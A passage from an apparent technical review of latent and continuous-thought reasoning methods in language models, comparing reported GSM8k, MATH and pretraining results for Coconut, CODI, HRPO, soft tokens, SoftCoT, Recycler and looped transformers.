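for two or three steps. If the answer position can't read the thoughts or their markers, accuracy falls to 3.8%. After a change to the second input, copying in just the first thought from the original run restores about 80% of the answers. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate results are visible in the thoughts, so even this model doesn't work through a long chain one thought at a time.

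### Answering three ways with one model

The models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer in three modes seem to contradict these results. On GSM8k, GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 22.4% when answering directly and 22.1% when using continuous thoughts. Llama scored 29.2% and 30.1%. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the thoughts contribute little or nothing when the training data are the same.

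But training on all three modes made the latent mode worse. GPT-2 scored 11 points below the 33.1% it reaches when trained on Coconut alone. CODI on Llama fell from 56.0% to 33.7%, slightly below the same model's direct answers. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, Cywiński and colleagues got 41.6% with thoughts and 36.7% without. Training a model to answer directly as well may make it less likely to develop useful thoughts, so these results can't show that the thoughts in the original models were useless.

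They do show that some of CODI's gain on GPT-2 comes from its training. Its direct answers reached 27.8%, compared with 16.8% for the separate no-CoT model, and an ordinary CODI model scored 25.6% without its continuous thoughts. So roughly 9 to 11 points of CODI's 25-point gain don't need continuous thoughts at test time. The remaining 14 to 16 points appear to come from latent reasoning.

### Testing for search in arithmetic

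Cui and colleagues looked for evidence of search on GSM8k because GPT-2 uses its continuous thoughts there. They first had to fix a problem with Coconut. When given fewer thoughts than usual, the model should write out the remaining steps, as it did in the earlier stages of training, but it skipped them and gave an answer. Their mixed-stage training restored the intended behaviour and also raised accuracy on natural-language solutions from 24.9% to 33.5%.

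They then let the repaired model begin with one to five thoughts and finish in text, sampling 100 continuations per problem. For comparison, a model trained on written reasoning began with the same number of written steps, always choosing the most probable token, and sampled the rest:

| Steps before sampling | Different next steps, latent / written | At least one right answer (%), latent / written | Majority answer right (%), latent / written |
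|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 / 3.7 | 82.3 / 62.2 | 44.2 / 44.1 |
| 3 | 20.0 / 2.7 | 75.7 / 48.3 | 40.0 / 42.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 / 1.3 | 69.1 / 44.1 | 39.4 / 43.6 |

Continuous thoughts leave far more possibilities open than written steps do. However, the number of possible next steps peaks early and then falls. Cui and colleagues call this implicit pruning and say that a breadth-first search would instead keep accumulating candidates. Their standard is stricter than the original claim by Hao and colleagues, who also said that the model eliminates wrong paths as it goes.

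Diverse answers are weak evidence of search, because a model that is unsure of the answer will also produce many different ones. Sampling a no-CoT model in the same way would show how much of the diversity comes from uncertainty, but the comparison doesn't include one. Keeping the right answer somewhere among 100 samples is also of limited use if the model can't pick it out, and the majority answer is no more accurate than with written reasoning.

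### How much of Coconut's lost gain came from the thoughts

With the pause-token models, we can split Coconut's gain on Llama 1B into the same parts as on GPT-2. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* gives Llama scores for pause tokens and Coconut but not for no-CoT, so the Llama column below takes its no-CoT baseline from Dilgren and Wiegreffe. The GPT-2 column is from Hao and colleagues.

| GSM8k accuracy (%) | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
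|---|---|---|
| No-CoT | 16.5 | 30.1 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | 24.1 | 26.8 |
| Curriculum with continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 33.2 |
| Change due to curriculum and extra positions | +7.6 | −3.3 |
| Change due to continuous thoughts | +10.0 | +6.4 |

Coconut's total gain is 14.5 points smaller on Llama than on GPT-2. Around 11 of those points come from the curriculum, which helps GPT-2 and seems to hurt Llama. Fewer than 4 come from the continuous thoughts, and that decline is uncertain because its sampling error is about 2.5 points.

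The borrowed no-CoT baseline of 30.1% weakens this comparison. The CoT-SFT Llama in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* scored only 53.3%, several points below most other groups' results, so a no-CoT model trained in the same way might score below 30.1%, and the harm from the curriculum would then be smaller. Still, two other results are consistent with the curriculum hurting and the thoughts helping. iCoT, which uses a curriculum without continuous thoughts, also fell below no-CoT on Llama 1B. Averaging Coconut's thoughts on Llama lowered its score by 5.8 points, close to the 6.4 points that the thoughts add here.

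Another result from the same experiments also suggests that the gains came from the curriculum. A version of Coconut that draws 30% of its training from other stages scores 51.7% on Llama, 18.5 points above ordinary Coconut. It still scores 49.4% with its continuous thoughts removed, so most of the improvement does not come from latent reasoning. The model may be writing out its steps, as it learned to do in the earlier stages. On GPT-2, removing the thoughts raises the same version's score from 30.8% to 39.1%, close to that of CoT-SFT.

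Latent reasoning did help GPT-2 on GSM8k, by about 10 points with Coconut and perhaps 15 with CODI. On Llama 1B, Coconut's thoughts still add around 6 points over pause tokens, but the model makes little use of their content, since it does nearly as well without it. CODI's thoughts account for most of its gain on both models.

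## Methods that keep the inputs of 1- to 8-billion-parameter models familiar

If unfamiliar inputs limit latent reasoning on large models, making those inputs resemble token embeddings should help. Several groups have tried this on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the models handle the new inputs well. But in most of these methods the model goes back to writing out its reasoning, so their success is weak evidence that a large model can reason in vectors alone.

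### How hidden states differ from embeddings

Hidden states can differ from token embeddings in length as well as in direction. The reason is easiest to see in a model that uses one table for both input and output, where the score of each token x is the dot product e(x) · h. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that the model gives every wrong token a score of zero. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the right token reaches a probability of 0.9 only if its score is

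    s = ln(9 × 128,255) ≈ 14

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the hidden state h has to be at least 14 times as long as an embedding. Real models can give wrong tokens negative scores, so this isn't a strict limit, but confident predictions tend to require long hidden states.

The extra length matters once h comes back as an input. The layers of GPT-2 and Llama compute each update from a rescaled copy of the current vector, then add the update to the vector itself:

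    x → x + f(rescaled x)

If x is 14 times longer than usual, f still produces the same update, but the update is 14 times smaller relative to x. The early layers then hardly change the vector. Fine-tuning or a trained projection like the one in CODI can correct for this.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, fed raw hidden states to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without first preparing the model for them. They trained it on MATH by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model produced nonsense and never earned any reward.

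This is the most direct sign of representation shift in a heavily pretrained model, but it shows only that the model can't use hidden states from the start. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts with one another, so it provides no training signal when every attempt fails. Supervised training does not have this problem. Yue and colleagues also trained CODI on the same Qwen model, and it reached 65.8% on GSM8k and 41.9% on MATH. It is unclear why Yerram and colleagues got only 44.5% and 14.5% with CODI on Qwen2.5-1.5B, though the two groups used different training solutions, which might explain some of the difference. Even the lower scores are far from zero, so the model can learn to use projected hidden states.

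*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives another possible sign of a mismatch. It adds random noise to latent thoughts to get varied answers, and recommends a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 for models based on GPT-2 and 0.01 to 0.03 for those based on Llama 3.2 1B, around 30 times less. However, the GPT-2 models were Coconut and CODI, which use hidden states, while the Llama models included CoLaR, whose latents come from token embeddings. Shorter vectors need less noise, so the gap may reflect the methods rather than the models.

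You et al. also tried dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's values. They recommend rates of 10 to 30% for GPT-2 and 1 to 3% for Llama. The models' earlier training might explain the difference, because GPT-2's standard code applies 10% dropout during training and Llama's applies none. The length of the vectors can't explain it.

### Shared and separate embedding tables

| Models | Input and output tables |
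|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | shared |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | shared |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B | shared |
| Qwen3 0.6B | shared |
| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | separate |
| Qwen2.5 7B | separate |

Separate tables can't be the main reason that latent reasoning transfers badly, because most of the losses occur in models that share their tables, including Coconut's loss on Llama 3B and CODI's on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Separate tables could still make the mismatch worse, as Liu, Min and Cheng argue.

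Separate tables don't guarantee failure either, since SIM-CoT's gain over no-CoT was about the same on Llama 8B as on Llama 3B. Coconut's gain was smaller on the 8B model, but that result was too uncertain to show much. These comparisons all change the model's size as well as its tables. A cleaner test would pretrain the same model twice, once with shared tables and once with separate ones.

The next two methods avoid the issue by converting the hidden state into token probabilities and using these as weights to average the input embeddings. The result is a mixture of vectors from the input table, even if the model has a separate output table.

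### Mixing a little of the hidden state into each token

Yue and colleagues call their method hybrid reasoning policy optimisation, or HRPO. At each step the model samples a token as usual, then adds a mixture of embeddings to that token's own embedding. With p(x) as the probability of token x, the mixture is

    m = Σ_x p(x) e(x) / ‖p‖

Dividing by ‖p‖, the length of the list of probabilities, keeps m about as long as a normal embedding. If the model divides its probability equally between four tokens, then ‖p‖ = 0.5 and m is half the sum of their embeddings, which is also what CoLaR would produce from those four tokens. A trained gate then combines the two parts:

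    next input = a ⊙ e(sampled token) + √(1 − a²) ⊙ i ⊙ m

Here ⊙ means that each number in a vector gets its own weight, and the weights in a and i are between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the weights in a are close to 1, so the input is almost an ordinary token. For example, if a weight in a is 0.99, the mixture's weight is √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14, and i reduces it further.

This gentle start helps. When Yue and colleagues fed the model only the mixture, it matched HRPO for a few hundred training steps, but then its reward collapsed and recovered only slowly. A mixture of embeddings is evidently familiar enough for the model to use at first, but it doesn't guarantee stable training.

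The natural baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which the model reasons in ordinary tokens. Yue and colleagues tested HRPO at four temperatures, a setting that controls how widely the mixture spreads over different tokens. The scores in their main comparison are the highest of the four:

| Accuracy (%) | GRPO | HRPO, best temperature | HRPO, average over four |
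|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8k | 71.1 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 50.2 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8k | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 60.2 | 61.3 | 60.4 |

Most of the small lead disappears in the last column. With 1,319 problems, a GSM8k score also has a standard error of at least 1 point, so HRPO and ordinary reinforcement learning are about equally good at mathematics. HRPO keeps 100% of written-reasoning accuracy only because it still writes its reasoning.

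The results are a little better on questions that require looking up facts, where the model also receives three passages from Wikipedia. On the 1.5B model, HRPO averages 33.7% across five sets of questions with the best temperature for each set, and 32.0% to 32.4% with one temperature for all five. The best reinforcement learning baseline averages 30.7%. On the 3B model, HRPO averages 36.4% to 37.8% with one temperature for all five sets, compared with 36.7% for GRPO, so whether HRPO leads depends on the temperature. Yue and colleagues suggest that the method helps smaller models more.

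It is unclear how much of HRPO's reasoning takes place in the mixtures. Their weight rises steadily during training, but this may not be because they help the model. Training also applies weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and in this gate that alone raises the mixtures' weight. Yue and colleagues set the decay high partly for this purpose. Removing the mixtures from a trained model at test time would be a better check.

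The written text isn't always a faithful record either. In one example, the model is simplifying (7⁻¹)⁻¹ and starts writing about methods of teaching music before it reaches the correct answer. This problem is easy enough that the model may not have needed any reasoning, so the correct answer doesn't show that reasoning took place in the mixtures. In other examples, the model switches between English and Chinese.

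### Soft tokens in training and ordinary tokens at test time

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, dropped the sampled token and trained models on noisy mixtures alone:

    next input = Σ_x p(x) e(x) + noise

The noise is about a third as large as a typical embedding. Reinforcement learning needs it because without any randomness every attempt at a problem would follow the same path. If n is the input before noise and ñ the input after it, the log-probability of that step is

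    log π(ñ) = −‖ñ − n‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where σ is the size of the noise. When an attempt succeeds, training therefore moves the model's noise-free inputs towards the noisy ones that worked. The error signal doesn't have to travel back through the whole chain of vectors, as it does in Coconut, so Butt and colleagues could train chains of up to 512 soft tokens instead of six thoughts. They also needed no written solutions.

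These mixtures are often close to single tokens. For example, a model might assign 3 a probability of 0.8 and 4 a probability of 0.2 after "12 / 4 =". The soft-token models use a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, so the next input is almost the embedding of 3. Butt and colleagues also trained a version with "fuzzy" tokens, where the temperature is so low that the input is the embedding of the most probable token plus the same noise. Fuzzy tokens are a useful control because they contain no mixture.

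The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with three training runs for each setting. Whichever kind of token a model trained on, it generally did best when it reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time. The scores below therefore come from models that write out their steps. All the trained models in the table learned from GSM8k problems, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample from the MATH test set:

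| Base model | Tokens in training | GSM8k (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MATH-500, any of 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | untrained | 71.4 | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| | ordinary | 75.9 | 34.6 | 72.4 |
| | fuzzy | 76.7 | 42.6 | 83.2 |
| | soft | 77.2 | 43.5 | 84.8 |
| Llama 8B | untrained | 82.6 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| | ordinary | 81.2 | 20.2 | 45.4 |
| | fuzzy | 83.7 | 44.6 | 83.1 |
| | soft | 82.6 | 44.7 | 83.9 |

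Ordinary training on GSM8k more than halves the 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500, while soft training doesn't lower it. This difference held across the three runs. The 8B model's single-answer score on MATH rises by only 0.3 points, although Butt and colleagues say that soft and fuzzy training improve results there. Soft training also leaves the model's GSM8k score unchanged, so it may preserve accuracy on MATH-500 because the model learns very little from it.

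The 3B results are more impressive. Soft training raises accuracy by almost 6 points on both GSM8k and MATH-500, while ordinary training raises it by 4.5 points on GSM8k and lowers it by 3.4 on MATH-500. GSM8k training cut the reasoning off after 128 tokens, which may have caused the drop by teaching the models to write solutions too short for MATH, but the models given soft and fuzzy training had the same limit and didn't lose accuracy.

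Fuzzy tokens protect the models about as well as soft tokens do, so the benefit doesn't depend on holding several candidate tokens in one vector. It more likely comes from the noise, or from some other difference between this form of reinforcement learning and the usual one.

Mixing tokens can even lower scores when the test problems resemble the training problems. After training on MATH, the 3B Llama scores 49.1% on MATH-500 with ordinary tokens, 48.5% with fuzzy tokens and 44.5% with soft tokens. The corresponding scores for Qwen are 59.0%, 58.1% and 54.7%. Butt and colleagues describe the three kinds of training as broadly comparable, which is accurate for most settings but not for these two.

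They also tested the models outside mathematics, on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text), ARC (science questions) and MMLU. Accuracy barely changed with any kind of training, but the probability of the correct answer sometimes fell. For Llama 8B on ARC, the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer rose from 2.82 to 3.13 with ordinary training, which made each token about 27% less probable, but stayed at 2.82 with soft training. For Qwen, it rose from 4.67 to 5.62 with ordinary tokens, 5.49 with soft tokens and only 4.74 with fuzzy tokens. The fuzzy tokens, which are the closest to ordinary ones, therefore again did at least as well as the mixtures.

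Soft and fuzzy training also preserve the variety of a model's answers. In the table, Llama 3B's chance of getting at least one of 32 attempts right falls by 10 points after ordinary training and rises slightly after soft training. Most of this advantage comes from keeping variety that the model already had before training.

*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses soft tokens mainly to explore during training, and its models use ordinary tokens at test time. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) instead keeps soft tokens at test time and reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy depends on the kind of noise used. On a 1.5B Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 61.4% with Gumbel noise, 56.8% with Dirichlet noise and 53.8% with Gaussian noise. Gumbel noise is normally added to the token scores, so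 the input is still a mixture of embeddings, whereas Gaussian noise added to the input vector itself moves it away from any such mixture. The lower accuracy with Gaussian noise may therefore mean that familiar inputs help, but the gap between Gumbel and Dirichlet noise suggests that something else matters too.

### A frozen model with vectors from a smaller one

Another way to protect a large model is not to train it at all. In Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SoftCoT*, a small assistant model reads the question followed by a few placeholder tokens, and its hidden states at the placeholders become "soft thoughts". A linear projection converts them to the size that the large model expects:

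    soft thoughts = Linear(assistant's hidden states)

The large model receives the question and the soft thoughts, then writes its reasoning and answer. Training adjusts only the projection. When the assistant is Llama 3.2 1B and the large model is Llama 3.1 8B, the projection has about 8.4 million parameters, 0.1% as many as the large model.

Xu and colleagues compared this with training the large model itself. They adapted Coconut to the larger models using LoRA, and they also used LoRA to train the models on ordinary written solutions:

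| GSM8k accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with written steps | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| Untrained, with placeholder tokens added | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Untrained, with a text hint from the assistant | 80.8 | 84.9 |
| LoRA on written solutions | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| Coconut with LoRA | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| SoftCoT | 81.0 | 85.8 |

SoftCoT beats the untrained models by 1.4 and 2.1 points, but a short written hint by less than a point. Over five runs, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen, so its lead over the hint could be due to chance. SoftCoT needs only six soft thoughts, while the written hint works best with about 24 tokens, so vectors seem to be a more compact way to pass information to the large model.

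The largest gain is on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Qwen's score rises from 49.7%, no better than guessing, to 60.6%. The soft thoughts may therefore have taught Qwen how to approach this kind of question, which a fixed prompt might also do. Training a single set of vectors for all questions would test this.

In SoftCoT, a separate assistant model produces all the soft thoughts in one pass, and a simple projection turns them into inputs that a frozen 8B model can use. This shows that a heavily pretrained model can use inputs that aren't token embeddings. However, the 8B model never receives its own hidden states as input, so it doesn't reason in a chain of continuous thoughts.

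### Does fine-tuning make instruction-tuned models forget?

Xu and colleagues conclude from the table above that Coconut doesn't suit instruction-tuned models, because models trained with it score lower than they did before. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. Their own baseline shows that continuous thoughts aren't responsible, since LoRA fine-tuning on written solutions also lowers accuracy, by 4.0 points on Llama and 1.9 on Qwen. Coconut scores about half a point higher than this baseline on both models.

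Coconut scored 76.1% here, compared with the 43.6% Hao and colleagues got with it on Llama 3 8B and the 64.1% SIM-CoT reached on Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning had already taught the models used here to solve such problems, but a model answering from a handful of continuous thoughts would still be unlikely to get so close to full written reasoning. The adapted version of Coconut probably still writes out some of its steps. If so, the result is weak evidence about purely latent reasoning on large models.

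Besides forgetting, the style of the training solutions could explain the drop. The 7,473 solutions in the original GSM8k training set are terse, while an instruction-tuned model normally explains each step. Training on these terse solutions may teach the model to write worse ones without erasing anything it knows. Yue and colleagues provide some evidence for this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 56.0% on GSM8k after training on the original solutions and 70.6% after training on solutions from QwQ, a larger reasoning model.

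To separate the two causes, researchers could fine-tune a model on its own correct solutions and check whether accuracy still falls. *SemCoT* (2025) reports a related comparison on Llama 2 7B, in which a small helper model produced more useful implicit reasoning than the large model did after LoRA training. The paper suggests forgetting as the likely reason but doesn't measure what the large model forgot, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

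CoT-SFT can therefore be too easy a baseline for latent methods. On an instruction-tuned model, a latent method could match CoT-SFT and still do worse than the original model without further fine-tuning.

### A separate latent module on GPT-2 and Qwen-3

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, used a second network, called a coprocessor, for the latent computation. Their base models were GPT-2 and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3. The coprocessor starts as a copy of the base model. It takes the base model's stored attention vectors and 16 trainable vectors as input and produces 16 latents, which the base model uses to continue the text.

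They tested three designs. The original one, from 2024, freezes the base model and gives it the latents as inputs at the bottom layer. A second design also freezes the base model but makes the coprocessor's vectors available at every layer. A third returns to bottom-layer inputs and trains both networks together. One baseline continues training the base model on the same amount of text. A stronger baseline also gives it 16 trainable vectors of its own, without any second network. The scores are averages over five general benchmarks:

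| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training only | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| Continued training with 16 trainable vectors | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Original design, frozen base | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| Latents at every layer, frozen base | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Both networks trained together | 48.5 | 49.4 |

On GPT-2, training both networks together doubles the number of parameters but adds only 0.4 points over the trainable vectors. On Qwen-3 the gain is 8.7 points, so the newer and more heavily trained model seems to benefit far more from latent computation.

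That reading is probably wrong, because continued training damaged Qwen-3. Coda-Forno and colleagues report that it lowered the model's accuracy even without latents, and they say such brittleness is expected after Qwen-3's extensive post-training (the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). The table compares the latent designs with this damaged model rather than the original, so some of the 8.7-point difference may come from avoiding the damage. Freezing the base model would avoid it most directly, but the best design also trains the base model, so avoiding damage may not fully explain the difference.

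Training on ordinary text made Qwen-3 worse, even though such text gives the model only familiar token embeddings. Heavily trained models can thus be hard to adapt for reasons other than unfamiliar inputs. This is relevant to Hwang and colleagues' widening-gap hypothesis and fits what Springer and colleagues found about long pretraining.

The general benchmarks require little step-by-step reasoning, so Coda-Forno and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on GSM8k and ProsQA with Coconut's curriculum. Training the two networks together again did about as well as using trainable vectors, and both methods clearly beat the two frozen designs. Adding latents left GSM8k accuracy roughly unchanged. In a third task, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as making 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Accuracy fell sharply for every design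 as the problems grew from three numbers to five, and extra latents helped only a little.

They conclude that the coprocessor mostly adds computation and doesn't reason in a new way. The trainable vectors perform well, which supports this conclusion because they are the same for every problem and can't contain intermediate results when they enter the model. The vectors resemble the pause tokens that accounted for part of Coconut's gain on GPT-2.

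### Staying close to embeddings without written steps

CoLaR is better evidence that familiar inputs help latent reasoning on larger models, because it doesn't write out its reasoning steps and still kept a larger share of CoT accuracy as model size increased. But on Llama 3B it trailed SIM-CoT, which uses hidden states as inputs.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, tried a looser constraint. Their model draws each latent thought from a normal distribution and decides for itself when to stop. Training rewards a chain of T thoughts according to

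    reward = answer quality × exp(−λT)

so that, among chains with equally good answers, shorter ones earn more. Early in training, random thoughts are unlikely to mean anything to the model, so an extra term pulls them towards reference vectors derived from written solutions. The pull then weakens, which leaves the model free to move away from those vectors if doing so earns more reward.

The paper reports 12.9% higher accuracy than CoLaR and another latent method after fine-tuning, with 34.5% shorter reasoning. On transfer tests, accuracy was 6.0% higher and reasoning was 19.9% shorter. Both the new reward and the reference vectors differ in this comparison, so the improvement can't be credited to familiar inputs alone. If the approach also works on larger models, it would suggest that latent thoughts need to start near familiar vectors but don't have to stay there.

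## Training the recurrence in from the start: Recycler and looped transformers

A model that receives hidden states as inputs throughout pretraining doesn't have to adapt to them afterwards. If heavy pretraining on words makes latent reasoning hard to add, such a model should benefit fully, and the same mechanism should work less well when added after pretraining. Several groups tested parts of this prediction in 2025 and 2026. Most of their models still write out their reasoning, so the comparisons usually measure whether recurrence improves on an ordinary model that does the same, rather than how much CoT accuracy remains without the text.

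### Recycler: the word and the hidden state together

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, published *Recycler* (2026) in October. Recycler gives the model both the chosen word and the hidden state that produced it. With A as a small trained network called an adapter, the input at position t+1 is:

    ordinary model:       e(x_(t+1))
    continuous thought:   h_t
    Recycler:             A(e(x_(t+1)), h_t)

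Suppose a model has just written the 3 in 12 / 4 = 3. An ordinary model starts the next position from the embedding of 3. Recycler also passes on the hidden state from the top of the network, which might contain information about the model's confidence in the 3 or how the 3 would be used next. The model has already computed this hidden state, so reusing it adds almost no time to text generation. HRPO also keeps the chosen word, but adds a mixture of embeddings instead of the hidden state.

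The idea came from multi-token prediction heads, small networks that take a hidden state and the next word's embedding and predict the word after that. ByteDance Seed found that a recurrent head with about 2% of the main model's parameters reached a loss comparable to that of a separate model about 25% of the main model's size. This shows that hidden states are useful inputs, but the comparison overstates the head's efficiency, because the main model did most of the computation when it produced the hidden state.

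### What early and late introduction can show

Recycler's training pipeline covers pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. ByteDance Seed reports that adding the adapter at a later stage still helps, but adding it earlier produces larger gains. The team also reports that Recycler outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters.

This comparison comes closer to testing the pretraining explanation than any comparison between GPT-2 and Llama, which differ in much more than pretraining. ByteDance Seed kept the mechanism the same and varied when it was introduced in training. Introducing it early worked better, as the explanation predicts.

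However, the amount of training with the adapter could explain the same order of results. An adapter present from the first token of pretraining gets far more training than one added for fine-tuning. The model that gets its adapter late may just need more training with it, even if its layers have not become less tolerant of hidden states. The stages also differ in their data and training objectives. An experiment could isolate the effect of timing by giving every model the same amount of training with the adapter, after different amounts without it.

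The success of late introduction is more informative, because the model has less practice with the recurrence and starts using it later. It rules out the strongest form of the pretraining explanation, in which a model trained only on words can no longer learn to use its own hidden states. But Recycler is an easier case than Coconut. Its input always includes the familiar embedding, so the adapter can rely on that at first and bring in the hidden state gradually. The model also still writes out its reasoning steps. A pretrained model could learn to use the hidden state under these conditions and still fail when it has to replace the word.

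### Early and late recurrence on mathematics problems

*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is closely related to Recycler and also reuses the previous token's hidden state. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) then trained one such model from scratch, converted another from the pretrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, and reported scores for both.

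Huang, Gu and colleagues feed the hidden state into every layer, not just the bottom one. In the converted model, the new connections start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original Qwen. They also rescale the hidden state before feeding it back, because it is far larger in magnitude than the input embeddings. This difference in scale is direct evidence of one part of representation shift in a heavily pretrained model, and simple rescaling is enough to correct it.

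Training has to get around the problem that made Coconut slow, since each position needs the finished state of the one before. Huang, Gu and colleagues approximate the chain with three passes over the whole text:

1. The first pass runs without any feedback.
2. The second gives each position the state that its predecessor had at the end of the first pass.
3. The third does the same with the states from the second pass.

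By the third pass, the feedback at a position depends on a chain of two earlier positions. During generation, the chain extends through all the text the model has written so far.

Both models then trained on several million mathematics problems with written solutions. The scores below come from training without a larger teacher model:

| Accuracy (%) | From scratch, GSM8k | From scratch, MATH-500 | Converted Qwen, GSM8k | Converted Qwen, MATH-500 |
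|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 31.8 | 23.6 | 49.3 | 36.2 |
| With feedback | 40.5 | 26.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 |
| Gain (points) | 8.7 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

On GSM8k, recurrence adds about twice as much when it is trained in from the start, which agrees with Recycler. On MATH-500, the two gains are nearly equal. Each score comes from a single run, and the standard error of a gain is about 2 points on GSM8k and 3 on MATH-500. Only the GSM8k gains are clearly above zero, and the difference between them could still be due to chance.

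The difference was wider when the models also learned from the largest available teacher. Feedback then improved the model trained from scratch by 10.7 points on GSM8k and 6.0 on MATH-500, compared with 3.8 and 4.0 for the converted model.

The two models differ in other ways, though. The one trained from scratch has 0.4 billion parameters and 12 layers, and was trained on only 2.6 billion tokens before the mathematics training, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers and was trained on trillions. Qwen also starts from a much higher score, which leaves less room for improvement. The model trained from scratch used feedback for about twice as many tokens overall, so the effect of introducing feedback earlier again can't be separated from the effect of training with it for longer.

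Extra training computation could explain part of the gain in both cases. A training step for the converted recurrent model took 2.3 times as long as one for ordinary Qwen. Still, several groups had found that CODI does badly on Qwen models, including this one. The same pretrained model can evidently make some use of its hidden states when it still writes out its steps.

### Continuous thoughts during pretraining

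In *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues went further by inserting a continuous thought after every word of the pretraining text. The thought's input is the previous hidden state, as in Coconut, and its output both predicts the next word and feeds into that word's position. The method needs no written solutions because the model trains by predicting ordinary text.

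They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of new text. Lower is better. Both models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token:

| Bits per byte | Relative time per word | 0.8 billion parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.0 | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary model with twice the layers | 2.0 | 0.798 | 0.767 |
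| Same layers run twice | 2.0 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
| Feedback from previous position | 1.1 | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| Feedback and one continuous thought | 2.3 | 0.783 | 0.742 |

The parameter counts in the headings are for the ordinary model in the first row. Feedback alone does as well as doubling the number of layers, or slightly better, and takes about half as long per word. Adding a continuous thought improves the score further.

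The combined improvement over the ordinary model is 0.035 at the smaller size and 0.046 at the larger one, so it grows slightly with model size, whereas Coconut's gain on GSM8k shrank. This would fit with Coconut's problem being that it adapted the model to recurrence late. But the two sizes are similar, and predicting text is a different task from solving problems without writing the steps.

The table doesn't equalise training compute. When Huang, He and colleagues did so, the model with one continuous thought reached 0.718 at the largest amount of compute they tested, compared with 0.729 for a model that runs the same layers twice and 0.717 for an ordinary model with twice the layers. Continuous thoughts therefore still help when training compute is equal, although the ordinary model, with nearly twice the parameters, does just as well.

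### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth means running the same block of layers several times for each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the best-known early example at scale. Their design has three parts. A prelude P turns the input x into vectors e, a recurrent block R revises a state s using e, and a coda C turns the final state into probabilities for the next word:

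    e   = P(x)
    s_0 = random noise
    s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))     for i = 1, ..., r
    p   = C(s_r)

A model with two layers in the prelude, four in the block and two in the coda stores eight layers of parameters. If the block runs r = 32 times, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The user can change r at test time to use more or less computation.

Recurrent depth uses hidden states differently from the other methods:

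| Method | Where the hidden state goes | Adds positions | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thought | to the next position, in place of a word | yes | removed |
| Recycler | to the next position, along with the word | no | kept |
| Recurrent depth | back into earlier layers at the same position | no | usually kept |

*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction between loops and Coconut. A loop refines the vector at an existing position, while a continuous thought becomes a new element of the sequence that later positions can attend to. *Looped Transformers* (2026) discusses methods that feed back averages of word embeddings and points out that calling a transformer repeatedly isn't enough to make it a recurrent-depth model.

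Looping a middle block should cause less representation shift in a pretrained model than feeding a continuous thought into the bottom layer, which received only token embeddings in pretraining. The middle layers have always received hidden states, and each layer adds its update to the same running vector, so a middle block's output is broadly the same kind of vector as its input. Looping the whole stack brings back the original mismatch, since the top layer's output returns to the bottom.

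### Looped models trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of loops randomly during training, with an average of 32, and backpropagated through at most the last eight to save time and memory. Accuracy rises substantially with more loops at test time, especially in mathematics and coding.

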